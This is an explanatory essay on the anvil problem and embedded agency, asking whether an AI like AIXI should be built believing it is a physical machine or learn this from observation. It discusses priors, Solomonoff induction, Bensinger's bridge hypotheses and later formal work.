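# Should an AI be built knowing that it is a physical thing, or learn it from observation?

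## What the question asks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI theory, raised the anvil problem as an objection to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The entry *Anvil Problem* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, quotes Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI and a computable variant of it would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He argues that such an agent cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computations. It might predict precisely how the anvil would fall and dent its casing, and still expect to go on choosing actions afterwards.

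No computer can finish the calculation that defines AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard for agents that people could build, and those agents would run on hardware that can be destroyed. A designer who wants to avoid Yudkowsky's outcome has two broad options: give the agent, before its first observation, the belief that some physical system carries out its thinking, or let it learn this from data, as it learns everything else. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, included a version of this choice in his list of open questions about AIXI when he asked whether an agent can learn self-preservation or whether parts of it must be innate.

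In this context, an agent is embodied if some physical system carries out its computations and other things in the world can affect that system. A program on a server therefore has a body, even without limbs. Its body includes processors, memory, a power supply and a cooling system, and someone can unplug that body, upgrade it or copy its contents to another machine.

### The loop between agent and environment

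The standard description of a learning agent is a loop that runs for *m* cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter's examples are a limb movement for the action and a camera image for the observation. The reward can be very sparse, such as +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 at all other times. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over the *m* cycles.

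The agent's only input is its percepts, and its only output is its actions. This describes a game-playing program well, because nothing that happens in the game can damage the computer the program runs on. Hutter reports that MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation of AIXI, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

The description fits a robot less well. Hutter imagines Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO controlled by AIXI. Its observations come from a camera and a microphone, its actions drive a loudspeaker and its limb motors, and part of its reward depends on its battery level and the condition of its body. Some of this robot's actions will drain the battery completely, which lowers the reward and also stops the loop of actions and observations.

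### Priors, and why a zero stays a zero

An agent that does not know its environment has to weigh possibilities. The Bayesian way of doing so starts with a hypothesis class, written $\mathcal{M}$, which is the collection of all the worlds the agent can consider. Each hypothesis $\nu$ in the class gives a probability $\nu(x)$ to any sequence of percepts $x$. The agent also attaches a weight $w_\nu$ to each hypothesis before it has seen anything, and these weights are its prior. Its own prediction is the weighted average

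$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(x),$$

and once it has observed $x$, Bayes' rule gives every hypothesis a new weight:

$$w_\nu(x) = \frac{w_\nu \, \nu(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave what happened a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if the probability was lower.

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to embodiment. Suppose an agent's camera shows a grey computer in the corner of a room, and let H be the hypothesis that this computer runs the agent. An engineer occasionally slows the computer down. The agent's picture stutters on 90 per cent of these occasions if H is true and on 10 per cent, from other causes, if H is false. An agent that starts with a 1 per cent probability for H and sees a stutter every time will reach 8 per cent after one trial, 45 after two, 88 after three and above 98 after four. An agent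 that starts at zero will stay there however many trials it sees, because each update multiplies zero by 0.9 and divides the result by a positive number.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) conclude in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that a hypothesis with zero weight might as well not be in the class. It contributes nothing to any prediction, and no amount of evidence can persuade an agent that assigns it zero weight.

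A prior can also assign zero probability to a hypothesis unintentionally. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) gives the example of an urn and the hypothesis that every ball in it is black. A statistician might spread the prior evenly over all proportions of black balls between 0 and 1. Any single proportion, including exactly 1, then has probability zero. After drawing a thousand black balls in a row, the statistician expects the next ball to be black with probability 1001/1002. But the hypothesis that all the balls are black still has probability zero, and the probability that the next thousand will all be black is only about one half.

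So an agent can predict each case well and still be unable to hold the general belief that explains the cases. With the grey computer, the agent would predict each stutter correctly but give no weight to the statement that the computer runs the agent. Whether this does any harm depends on how far the agent has to reason beyond the cases it has seen, and the anvil is a case it has not seen.

### Solomonoff induction

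In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed putting every computable explanation into the class. Each hypothesis is then a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the program's output is its prediction. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a 20-bit program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with this class and this prior.

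Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, lists avoiding the zero-prior problem among the method's merits. The hypothesis "All balls are black" corresponds to a short program, which has a positive weight, so observing black balls can confirm it. But the method avoids the problem only for computable hypotheses. AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a working AIXI lies outside this class.

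A designer still has some freedom in choosing the universal machine, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The designer could therefore pick a machine on which "a physical computer runs this agent" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the usual reassurance that, when the sequence is computable and deterministic, changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that different Solomonoff priors converge as data come in, but objects that computable approximations, which are all that engineers could build, do not deliver this universal convergence. If that is right, a buildable agent always starts from a prior that somebody chose. An agent that "learns from observation" still has a prior, though a different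 one from an agent with built-in beliefs.

### AIXI in one line

AIXI joins Solomonoff's prior to the loop. Hutter's simplest version chooses its action in cycle *k* as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program $q$ is a candidate environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $U$ is the universal machine, and $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ is the string of percepts it prints when it runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum runs over the programs whose output matches the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$, where $o$ is an observation and $r$ a reward. Some of these percepts have already occurred, so the sum excludes any program whose output doesn't match them, and this is the only way AIXI learns.

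The square bracket sums the rewards from the present cycle to the last. Each $\sum$ before it averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each $\max$ picks the action with the highest average. They alternate because a later action may depend on the percepts received by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

Suppose AIXI is in the last cycle of its life and two programs still fit its observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the longer one predicts the reverse. AIXI goes left, because the shorter program has four times the weight. If the longer program predicted a reward of 5 for going right, AIXI would go right, because the weighted rewards would favor right by five to four. AIXI will act on an explanation to which it assigns a low probability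 if the predicted reward is large enough, which is part of why it is inclined to experiment.

The anvil problem is visible in the formula. Programs receive the actions as input, and no program can alter how later actions are chosen, because the $\max$ operators determine them up to cycle *m*. A program $q$ can describe an anvil, a crushed computer, a camera picture that goes black, and even a world in which the agent's actions no longer have any effect, but it can't describe a world in which the calculation that picks the actions stops or starts to give different results. As *Anvil Problem* explains, the definition assumes that the reward-maximising action will always be taken, even when something has predictably destroyed or changed the machine that was to choose it.

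In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, because it treats its policy, the rule by which it chooses, as something that no event in the environment can overwrite. They note that people usually assert these failures of AIXI-like agents without proving them, and one purpose of their paper is to find out which can be proved. According to the forum entry, however, carefully redefining what AIXI does after actions it would not have chosen may patch the anvil problem in practice.

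Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI's trouble lies in its hypotheses, and not just in the impossible amount of computation it requires. The hypotheses place a barrier between its thinking and the world, with only sensory bits and action bits passing through. AIXItl, a variant that limits the length of the programs it considers and the time it spends per cycle, could be built in a large enough universe. It would be a physical object, affected by its surroundings in ways it could not see, but it would still reason as though the barrier existed. On his argument, faster computers would therefore not help.

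### Agents outside the world and agents within it

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave this contrast its best-known form in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Alexei represents a dualistic (in older usage, Cartesian) agent. AIXI is the theory of how agents like him work, but there is no comparable theory for agents like Emmy.

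They list four respects in which an embedded agent such as Emmy differs from Alexei:

- She has no well-defined channels for input and output. The world may contain copies of her, for instance, and then it is unclear which actions count as hers.
- She is smaller than her world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and parts can break or work against each other.

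AIXI is uncomputable, so it differs in kind from the environments it considers, which are all computable.

Demski and Garrabrant draw four research problems from these complications and present the four as views of a single problem. Decision theory is the problem of what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world, so that there is no function that takes an action as input and returns an outcome. Embedded world-models is the problem of forming good beliefs about a world too large to fit into the agent, so that the true hypothesis is not among those it can consider. Robust delegation concerns an agent that creates a more intelligent successor, or turns itself into one, and needs that successor to keep serving the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from pursuing goals that conflict with those of the whole.

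What an agent is and how it reasons are separate questions. Every agent that anyone builds is embedded, even one built from AIXI's formula. "Cartesian" describes the model that the agent uses, or that its designers use to think about it. For many purposes, the mismatch between a Cartesian model and an embedded agent is harmless, as the game-playing programs show. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise accepts a clean separation between agent and environment as sufficient for the usual setting of one learner and one environment, but argues that it fails in real life, where the environment may contain other agents that reason in much the same way.

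Believing "I am a physical thing" would therefore not turn Alexei into Emmy. Someone could tell an agent the truth about its hardware without solving any of the four research problems, because the agent would still need a way of reasoning that could use this information.

### What "given a priori" can mean

Saying that an agent should know something a priori, before any observation, can mean different things. In the weakest sense, the designer *admits* the hypothesis by including it in the agent's hypothesis class with some positive weight, however small. In a stronger sense, the designer *favours* it by giving it a high initial weight. In the strongest sense, the designer *fixes* it by giving it probability 1.

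Suppose H is false and the agent runs in a data centre in another city, so the picture stays smooth when the engineer slows the grey computer down. An agent whose designer favoured H at 90 per cent drops to 50 per cent after one such trial, to 10 after two and to about 1 after three. If the designer fixed H at 100 per cent, it stays there however many trials follow, for the same arithmetical reason that a probability of zero stays at zero. Rathmanner and Hutter think that Bayesians should assign 0 or 1 only to logical contradictions and tautologies, and by that rule nobody would fix a belief about hardware.

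An agent makes fewer errors while learning if it starts with a higher weight on the true hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter show that in a deterministic world, the total probability that the agent gives to wrong next percepts, summed over all time, never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. This bound is 4.6 for a weight of 1 per cent, about 0.1 for 90 per cent, and zero for certainty. For a true hypothesis that takes a 1000-bit program to write down, it is 693. The agent learns to predict correctly in all of these cases. A higher weight on one hypothesis leaves less for the others, since the weights cannot add up to more than 1.

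The bound limits the number of errors, regardless of how much harm each one does. A wrong guess about the weather adds as much to the total as a wrong guess about the anvil, even though the second destroys the agent. Much of the disagreement about built-in knowledge is over how often such fatal errors happen early.

Both sides need the AI to be able to represent the hypothesis that it is a physical thing, because otherwise it could not learn this from observation. They disagree about whether the designer should also make the AI favour that hypothesis from the start, or fix it as a belief that observation cannot change.

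### What there is to be given

There is also more than one thing for an agent to know about its embodiment. Four matters are easy to run together:

- that it is physical at all, so that some system in the world carries out its computations
- which part of the world that system is
- what that system is like: how much memory it has, where its sensors sit, how hot it can get before it fails
- what program it runs

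An agent can have any of these without most of the others. People, for example, rarely doubt which body is theirs, but they are often wrong about its condition and know almost nothing about the program their brain runs, if brains run programs at all. An AI, by contrast, could have its complete source code in memory and not know which of ten thousand identical machines is executing it.

The four also differ in how long they stay true. When an operator moves a program to a newer server, its location and hardware change, but the program stays the same and is still physical. A robot that loses an arm has a different body in the same place. An agent that keeps learning may rewrite part of its own program every day. A designer could fix the belief that the agent is physical with little risk that it will ever turn out false. But a fixed belief that the agent runs on one particular machine would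 become false at the next migration, and the agent could not correct it because it would hold the belief with probability 1.

Locating the agent in the world requires both a fact about hardware and a rule that matches the agent's experiences and decisions to physical states. For example, the rule might specify which voltages in which chip are the agent's picture of the room. If the agent can revise the rule, it is called a bridge hypothesis. A designer who favours a bridge hypothesis allows for the possibility that the operator may move the program to other hardware.

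## The case for building the belief in

Rob Bensinger's series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, makes the fullest case for building the belief in. He posted it over the winter of 2013 to 2014, and many of the ideas were Yudkowsky's. According to a note under the opening post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Yudkowsky wrote down his thoughts on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger then worked out how to present the ideas, and several people, including Yudkowsky, commented on his drafts.

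Bensinger and Yudkowsky call the problem naturalized induction. They argue that the leading models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. An agent built on such a model could collect any amount of data about its hardware without learning that the hardware does its thinking, so the designer has to build in what the agent cannot learn from data. They want to change the form of the agent's hypotheses so that a typical one describes a world with the agent in it, and let the agent learn the facts about its machine from evidence.

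### What AIXI's equation takes for granted

Bensinger wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. His central claim is that AIXI, whatever it has observed, predicts that its future actions will follow from correct updating on the memories it has now. It does so because this assumption is part of the equation that defines AIXI.

The $\max$ operators introduce the assumption by determining AIXI's later actions in advance. The operator for a cycle ten steps ahead uses the whole string of percepts, which assumes that the machine will still have all of them, unaltered. In a physical computer, that depends on parts that can fail.

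Suppose a robot has read the four-digit code of a safe and will earn 10 points for opening it. A short corridor to the safe passes a strong magnet that will erase the code from the robot's memory. A longer corridor avoids the magnet, but using it deducts 1 point. A robot that plans as AIXI does compares 10 points with 9 and takes the short corridor, because it plans to enter the code it has already read. It arrives without the code, and a single guess earns 0.001 points on average. A robot that treated its memory as physical would compare 0.001 points with 9 and take the longer corridor.

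Knowing more physics does not help the first robot. It may know exactly how the magnet's field weakens with distance and which cells will flip, but nothing connects this knowledge about some cells in a corridor to the step in its plan where it types the code.

### The transistor scanner

Xia first answers that AIXI has no trouble with self-models and only lacks data. Hutter's equations don't restrict what designers can feed into the sensory channel, so Xia proposes building AIXItl, the variant with limits on program length and computing time, and attaching a scanner that sweeps over its transistors. The scanner sends AIXItl a 0 for each transistor in a positive state and a 1 for each in a negative state. AIXItl would learn from its ordinary sensors how its body relates to its surroundings, and from the scanner how its patterns of computation correspond to its physical configuration. Xia thinks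 this data is all AIXItl needs to arrive at a description of its own hardware, if the simplest explanation of the data includes one.

Bensinger accepts that the scanner would make AIXItl very good at predicting the scanner's readings. In the example of the robot and the safe, the scanner would report the state of the cells that hold the code, and the robot could predict that the magnet will turn these readings to noise. But the readings arrive as percepts, like a camera picture of a wall. The robot's plan for the keypad still starts from its complete history of percepts, which includes the code. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that pointing a sensor at the storage cells cannot reduce AIXI's confidence that its memories will survive damage to its body.

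The robot is missing the belief that its next decision depends on its transistors. It can have every true belief about the transistors themselves and still lack this one.

Xia then suggests schooling the agent in a controlled setting. Engineers could make many slightly harmful modifications to it, such as putting a magnet on fuse 32 that slows its right arm, until it has a correct model of which hardware changes go with which changes in behaviour. Bensinger grants that this might work for arms but doubts that it works for memory, because an agent that forgets the tampering has learned little from it. He also objects to combining the schooling with rewards and punishments, since the agent would then learn what its programmers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is actually dangerous.

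### Why a better theory inside AIXI does not take over

Xia's strongest point is that AIXI's hypothesis class includes every computable way of predicting percepts. If a reasoner that knows it is physical predicts better than a Cartesian one, some program in the class already reasons that way. That program should gain weight as the data come in, and AIXI should come to rely on its predictions. Xia remarks that a sufficiently large AIXItl contains a copy of Bensinger thinking about AIXItl.

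Bensinger answers that a program gains weight only by predicting percepts better than other programs do. Suppose that programs N and M both predict everything the agent has seen so far, but N includes an extra rule that the percepts will change radically when an anvil lands on the agent's computer. M has no such rule and predicts that the percepts will continue much as before. If the rule takes 10 bits to write down (an invented figure), N starts with about a thousandth of M's weight. Every observation before the first anvil leaves this ratio unchanged, because both programs predict it equally well. The agent may therefore contain an accurate theory of its own destruction and still have no reason to favor it.

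This part of the argument depends most on details nobody has worked out. Bensinger argues that the agent's history will be a complicated mix of ups and downs, and that the shortest program to reproduce it is very unlikely to end in a permanent, unprecedented change at just the moment the anvil falls. He does not prove that M is always shorter than N. Xia objects that some sequences make their own end predictable. After 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, for example, a good predictor expects 2 and then perhaps zeros forever. Bensinger replies that a lifetime of camera pictures does not look like that sequence.

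People get past the same difficulty by comparing themselves with others. They see other people die, lose abilities after a blow to the head or behave strangely under a drug, and they conclude that the same would happen to them. AIXI can predict what drugs and blows do to human brains, which are computable, but it cannot conclude that it is a similar kind of thing. *The Problem with AIXI* extends this to two physically identical machines of this type. If they met, neither could apply what it learned about the other's computations to itself, because AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class and AIXItl is too long a program to be in its own.

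One commenter under the post disagreed, and imagined several AIXItl machines in a room with cameras, mirrors and cables that let each machine read the others' percepts. He suggested that after some years, the shortest program that explains all this data might compute every machine in the room in the same way, including the observer. If an anvil then fell on one machine and its percepts turned to garbage, the others would have reason to avoid anvils. Another commenter, responding to a similar proposal, argued that destroying a twin does not end the observer's own stream of percepts, so it is just one more input to explain. Neither commenter proved anything about which program is shortest.

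Bensinger wrote in the same discussion that if AIXI starts out without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, then his criticism is very wrong.

### Bridge hypotheses

Xia then asks for the alternative, complaining that "'Let's be more naturalistic' is a bumper sticker, not an algorithm." Bensinger proposes giving the agent bridge hypotheses, an answer he calls "still informal".

AIXI already has a fixed rule, which Bensinger calls a bridge axiom, that links its experiences to the world it models. If the program that AIXI treats as its environment prints a 3, AIXI experiences a 3. AIXI can vary only the program, so it can consider any computable source for its percepts, but it can't consider the hypothesis that an experience of "3" is identical with a certain pattern of bits inside the environment.

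A naturalized agent could revise this rule. It would pair each bridge hypothesis with a physical hypothesis, which describes a world and its laws without mentioning what anyone experiences. It would judge each pair as a whole, preferring pairs that are simple and make its data likely. *The Problem with AIXI* contrasts the kinds of universe the two agents look for. AIXI looks for the simplest program that could act on its sensory channel, so it is in effect looking for a universe set up specifically to send it these percepts. The naturalized agent looks for a universe that would happen to include something like itself in the ordinary course of events.

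This reverses the ranking of M and N. In a world described by physical laws, the law that an anvil crushes any computer it lands on also covers the agent's computer. The hypothesis that the agent's percepts will continue after the anvil now needs an extra clause exempting that one computer, so it takes more bits to describe. The agent can correctly predict what its first anvil will do from what anvils have done to other things.

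*Building Phenomenological Bridges* argues that an AI needs the bridge however good its description of the world is, because the description and the AI's experience come in different formats. The description is in terms of atoms or quantum fields. The experience is something like "red here, green there", without a label that explains the underlying physics. Even an AI that put itself under a microscope and found transistors with positive and negative voltages would still have to work out whether the positive voltage corresponds to the 1 or the 0 that it finds when it inspects its own data.

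Bridges can cover more than the senses. An agent that can sense how much memory it is using has evidence that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. A bridge can also link a decision to the movement that follows it. Bridges can be wrong, too. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and people had to open skulls and look through microscopes to find out that it does their thinking.

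### Cai and its two explanations

The post illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai assumes that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change from moment to moment by fixed local laws. The grid is three tiles by three, each tile is white, black or grey, and Cai believes it is the black tile in the middle. No influence travels diagonally, so Cai can only sense the four tiles that share an edge with it.

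Cai's data are a sequence of colours, where C stands for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

It has to predict what comes next. Cai supposes that each group of four shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. The odd item is the northern tile in the third group, which changes from yellow to cyan and changes back in the fourth.

According to Hypothesis A, Cai sees colours the same way in every direction: black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. So the northern tile really did turn black and then white again, and the laws of the world have to account for it. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile. Without that last exception, Cai's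 own tile would turn white on the next step.

Hypothesis B has a single law, which is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes. Under B, no tile turned black. A grey tile moved into the northern position, and Cai misread it because northern grey tiles look cyan instead of magenta. B has simpler physics than A but a more complex bridge, and both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. They differ about the present state of the world and what Cai will see in future.

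The post gives no numbers, so the following ones are invented to show how an agent could weigh the two hypotheses. Each is the number of bits needed to write down one part of a hypothesis.

| | Physics | Bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Hypothesis B | 22 | 12 | 34 |

B's bridge is 6 bits longer than A's, but its physics is 8 bits shorter, so B takes 34 bits to describe and A takes 36. If a description of $\ell$ bits gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, the prior odds of B against A are $2^{-34}/2^{-36} = 4$. If there are no other candidates, Cai starts by giving B a probability of 80 per cent.

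Now let a new group of colours arrive to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B only 0.1. (Both allow for an occasional faulty reading.) The odds become

$$\frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = 4 \times \frac{0.1}{0.8} = \frac{1}{2},$$

so that A now leads by two to one. After another such group it leads by sixteen to one, and Cai has changed its mind both about the laws of its world and about how its own eyes work.

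Suppose instead that the designer was sure of B's bridge and fixed it as an axiom. Hypothesis A uses a different bridge, so it has zero weight, and no evidence can raise it. Cai can still replace B's physics, but only with physics that uses the same bridge. Let C be such a hypothesis, one that predicts the colours as well as A does but has contorted laws that take 45 bits. The fixed bridge adds no bits, so C starts 23 bits behind B, at odds of about eight million to one against. Each new group of colours multiplies C's odds by eight, a gain of 3 bits, so C needs eight groups to overtake B, compared with the one group Cai needed when the bridge was revisable.

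When Cai finally favours C, it predicts colours well but has the wrong picture of the world. It mistakes a black tile to its north for a grey one. If its designers wanted it to fill the grid with grey tiles, it might leave that tile alone and count the job as done. Worse, if the axiom makes no allowance for faulty readings, a single magenta patch in the north would contradict every hypothesis Cai has, because under B's bridge no tile to the north ever looks magenta. Cai could not then update by Bayes' rule, since that would require dividing by zero.

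How heavily an agent penalizes complicated bridges matters as much as whether it can revise them. If the penalty is too small, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* warns, the agent can justify absurd worlds, such as a universe consisting of one apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If the penalty is too large, the agent will conclude that the world is full of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states, since that allows the simplest bridge. The post does not specify how large the penalty should be.

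### Why the bridge should not be an axiom

Bensinger and Yudkowsky object to coding in a single bridge, an account of how an AI's perceptual states arise from physics, and declaring it certain. Nobody has infinite confidence in any such account, or in quantum field theory as the final truth about matter. Making the AI more certain than its programmers have reason to be gives it no extra knowledge. The objection is stronger if the hardware is likely to change. They conclude that an AI without revisable bridges will either be unable to reason at all or reason its way into disaster.

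One reader asked why the programmers could not just start the machine and tell it, "Hey, this laptop is you", as parents tell children that they think with their brains. Bensinger answered that Solomonoff induction has no way to express this, because AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print digits, and "this laptop is me" is not a statement about which digits come next. The designers would first need a formalism in which the statement means something. He added that if they then gave the agent a prior of this kind, they would have to make sure it was a hypothesis the agent could update, not an axiom.

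This exchange is the closest the posts come to addressing whether to build the belief in. The designer must let the agent consider that it is a physical thing, and may for convenience favour the hypothesis that it is a particular laptop, but must not make that belief unchangeable. The posts do not argue that an agent able to consider being physical would also need to start with a high probability of it.

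### How much physics to build in

Even the modest proposal requires the designer to decide what counts as a world. In *Bridge Collapse*, the follow-up to the post about Cai, Bensinger (2014) wrote that since our world is made of physics, we want a physicalist AI, not one that thinks everything consists of "monads, or abstract objects, or morality fluid". Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that we do not yet know that our world is made of physics, even though it seems to be. He thought it would be a mistake to hard-code an ontology of wave-particles, because things might turn out to consist of strings or branes. Likewise, he argued, if our universe is a simulation and the universe that runs it follows quite different rules, an AI that can only consider "physical" theories will never find out.

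Bensinger agreed that the worry was serious and broke it into three questions. How much of today's science is it safe to presuppose? Could physics as we know it be a high-level approximation to a mathematical structure that looks nothing like it? And does it matter if the world turns out to be non-computable while the AI can represent only computable worlds? His own example was an AI built around 1900. Its builder might have thought it safe to define "physical" as "made of atoms", and the AI could then have represented only configurations of atoms.

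He replied to Kokotajlo that a physicalist agent, as he uses the term, need not rule any hypotheses out. In principle, a naturalized agent could consider anything a human can and give the stranger ideas vanishingly small priors. In practice, he suspected that its designers would have to leave some of those ideas out altogether. Another commenter, glomerulus, objected that evidence can never raise a prior of zero, whereas an AI that starts out 99 per cent confident that "the sky is orange" will soon correct its mistake.

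Bensinger did not dispute this, but he answered that the AI's hypothesis space might still have to be narrower than ours because people have to check it. He wrote that designing a self-correcting way of forming beliefs is harder than living inside one. Before anyone switches the machine on, people of roughly ordinary intelligence must satisfy themselves that its prior is sensible, and they can only do so if the prior is simple and uniform. Weighting hypotheses by program length meets that condition, since one short rule assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis, though it assigns none to non-computable ones. The designers need a new weighting rule for each further kind of world they admit, and they may get the rule wrong. An agent that can believe in witches, and that starts with slightly too high a prior for one of them, might be harder to correct than an agent that cannot form the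 thought. Bensinger also noted that the narrower agent would lose less than one might think, because human brains are computable and it could therefore still predict what people say about uncomputable objects.

Kokotajlo was not persuaded that open-mindedness is so hard to formalize. Humans manage to be open-minded, and he saw no reason to make an AI more limited than we are. He thought the designers need only a general notion of a hypothesis about the lowest level of description of the world. Bensinger doubted that anyone could find a principled definition of that notion that includes "the world is made of partless fundamental ideas" but excludes "colorless green ideas sleep furiously."

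By the end, Bensinger and Kokotajlo disagreed less than it seems. Kokotajlo accepted that the truth probably resembles contemporary physics and wanted the prior to reflect that, so both would favour physical worlds. They still disagreed about whether the strange alternatives should get a tiny weight or none. If learning is the only concern, Kokotajlo and glomerulus have the stronger argument, since giving an alternative a tiny weight does the agent almost no harm if it is false. Bensinger's case depends on a claim about engineering. He suspected that nobody would be able to vet the wider prior in time.

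### Whether an agent could do without bridges

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a short post from January 2014, Bensinger criticizes his own remedy, calling bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". They draw a permanent line between two categories of belief, and designers may set the complexity penalty for one category too high or too low relative to the other. A bridging scheme that works in one kind of brain may also fail when the agent adds hardware to its visual system and begins to have new kinds of experience. The division itself also looks suspicious, because if the world is purely physical, an agent that fully understands it should have beliefs that simply look like the world, with no separate category for its own sensations.

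He answers that last point with "Yes and no". An agent may well discover that its sensations are physical events and stop believing in two kinds of stuff. But learning from experience still takes a process that produces updates and a process that receives them. If nothing received the updates, the agent would see colours but never form expectations. If nothing produced them, its beliefs would never change. If it had both processes but no bridge between them, it would collect data and throw them away. He writes that one universe is not necessarily best seen with one eye, and that a unified world likewise does not require a mind with only one kind of representation.

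Bensinger allowed for one possible exception, updateless decision theory, which several commenters had proposed. An agent using this theory chooses a complete policy in advance and never revises its hypotheses, so it doesn't need a rule for revising them from experience. Bensinger admitted that he did not understand the theory well enough to say whether it solves the problem.

A commenter under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argued the opposite, that AIXI would learn a bridge without having one built in. Let $S(t)$ be the state of the world at time $t$. To predict its percepts, AIXI needs a function $f$ that finds the machine running AIXI within $S(t)$ and reads off that machine's input, so that the percept at time $t$ is $f(S(t))$. This $f$ is a bridge, and AIXI would learn it through ordinary prediction.

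The same commenter pointed out how this could go wrong. Suppose the inputs are stored in a row of capacitors. A natural choice for $f$ is "the electric fields at these points in space". If something smashes the capacitors, those points still have electric fields, so $f$ still returns values and the agent expects to keep having percepts. The bridge is accurate while the machine is whole, so no earlier observation would have exposed the error. It fails when the capacitors are destroyed, which is when, by Bensinger's argument, the agent most needs it. If this is right, building in a bridge matters less than building in a reason to prefer bridges that refer to a working computer over bridges that refer to places.

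### From posts to a formal problem

Neither Bensinger nor Yudkowsky gave a full algorithm for naturalized induction. In the dialogue, Xia says that nobody has shown mathematically that a prior over simple worlds and simple bridges leads to better results, and that the proposal may be too informal for its flaws to show yet. Bensinger calls that "a completely reasonable worry". He is optimistic because humans do not drop anvils on their own heads, which he takes to mean that some better way of reasoning must exist. One reader replied that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by exactly that kind of mistake if their parents had not watched them.

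The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, next tried to state the problem precisely. In January 2015 it published *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a technical report by its researcher Nate Soares (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). The report starts from an agent that is inside its environment and smaller than it. In the problem of induction, the agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe "which embeds (and computes) the agent". In the problem of interaction, it must learn to achieve complex goals in that universe. These correspond to Solomonoff's problem of prediction and Hutter's problem of action, except that the agent is inside the environment rather than outside it.

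The words in brackets make the induction problem much harder than Solomonoff's. A Solomonoff hypothesis only has to print the right percepts. In Soares's problem, a hypothesis has to contain a process that carries out the agent's own computations, and the percepts have to reach that process through events in the world. Every acceptable hypothesis therefore describes something larger than the agent considering it, so the agent cannot test one by running it in full. Soares explores the resulting difficulties but does not claim to have overcome them.

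Four years later, Demski and Garrabrant still described their account of embedded agents as an informal survey of obstacles. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel published *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the first proposal presented as a formal theory of naturalized induction. It defines an operation that determines, roughly, which computations a given physical universe runs.

### Which bridges are simple

A prior that favors simple bridges requires a standard for which bridges are simple. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (SI is Solomonoff induction), posted on LessWrong in November 2025, raises this question again. The post is about human consciousness and examines an argument from a talk by a writer who goes by cube_flipper. But the argument treats a theory of consciousness as a bridge hypothesis, so much of it also applies to a machine trying to identify which physical events are its own inputs.

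The argument starts from a model of the world with three parts: a complete physics, a bridge that maps any region of space and time to the experiences there, and a pointer that picks out one region as the agent's own. Bensinger's bridge hypotheses had combined the bridge and the pointer. When they are separate, an agent can use the same bridge for itself and every other machine, and it has to revise only the pointer when it moves to a new server of the same kind.

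One sort of bridge then identifies experiences with a definite and fairly simple physical quantity, such as a pattern in the electromagnetic field. A rival sort identifies them with computations, whatever hardware performs them. The argument is that the second sort takes more bits to specify. Both have to pick out physical events, but a computational bridge must also interpret them. Electrical components make up logic gates, the gates carry out machine code, and there may be several layers of programming language above that. If the bridge has to describe every layer, it becomes longer, and a simplicity prior will give it less probability than the physical one.

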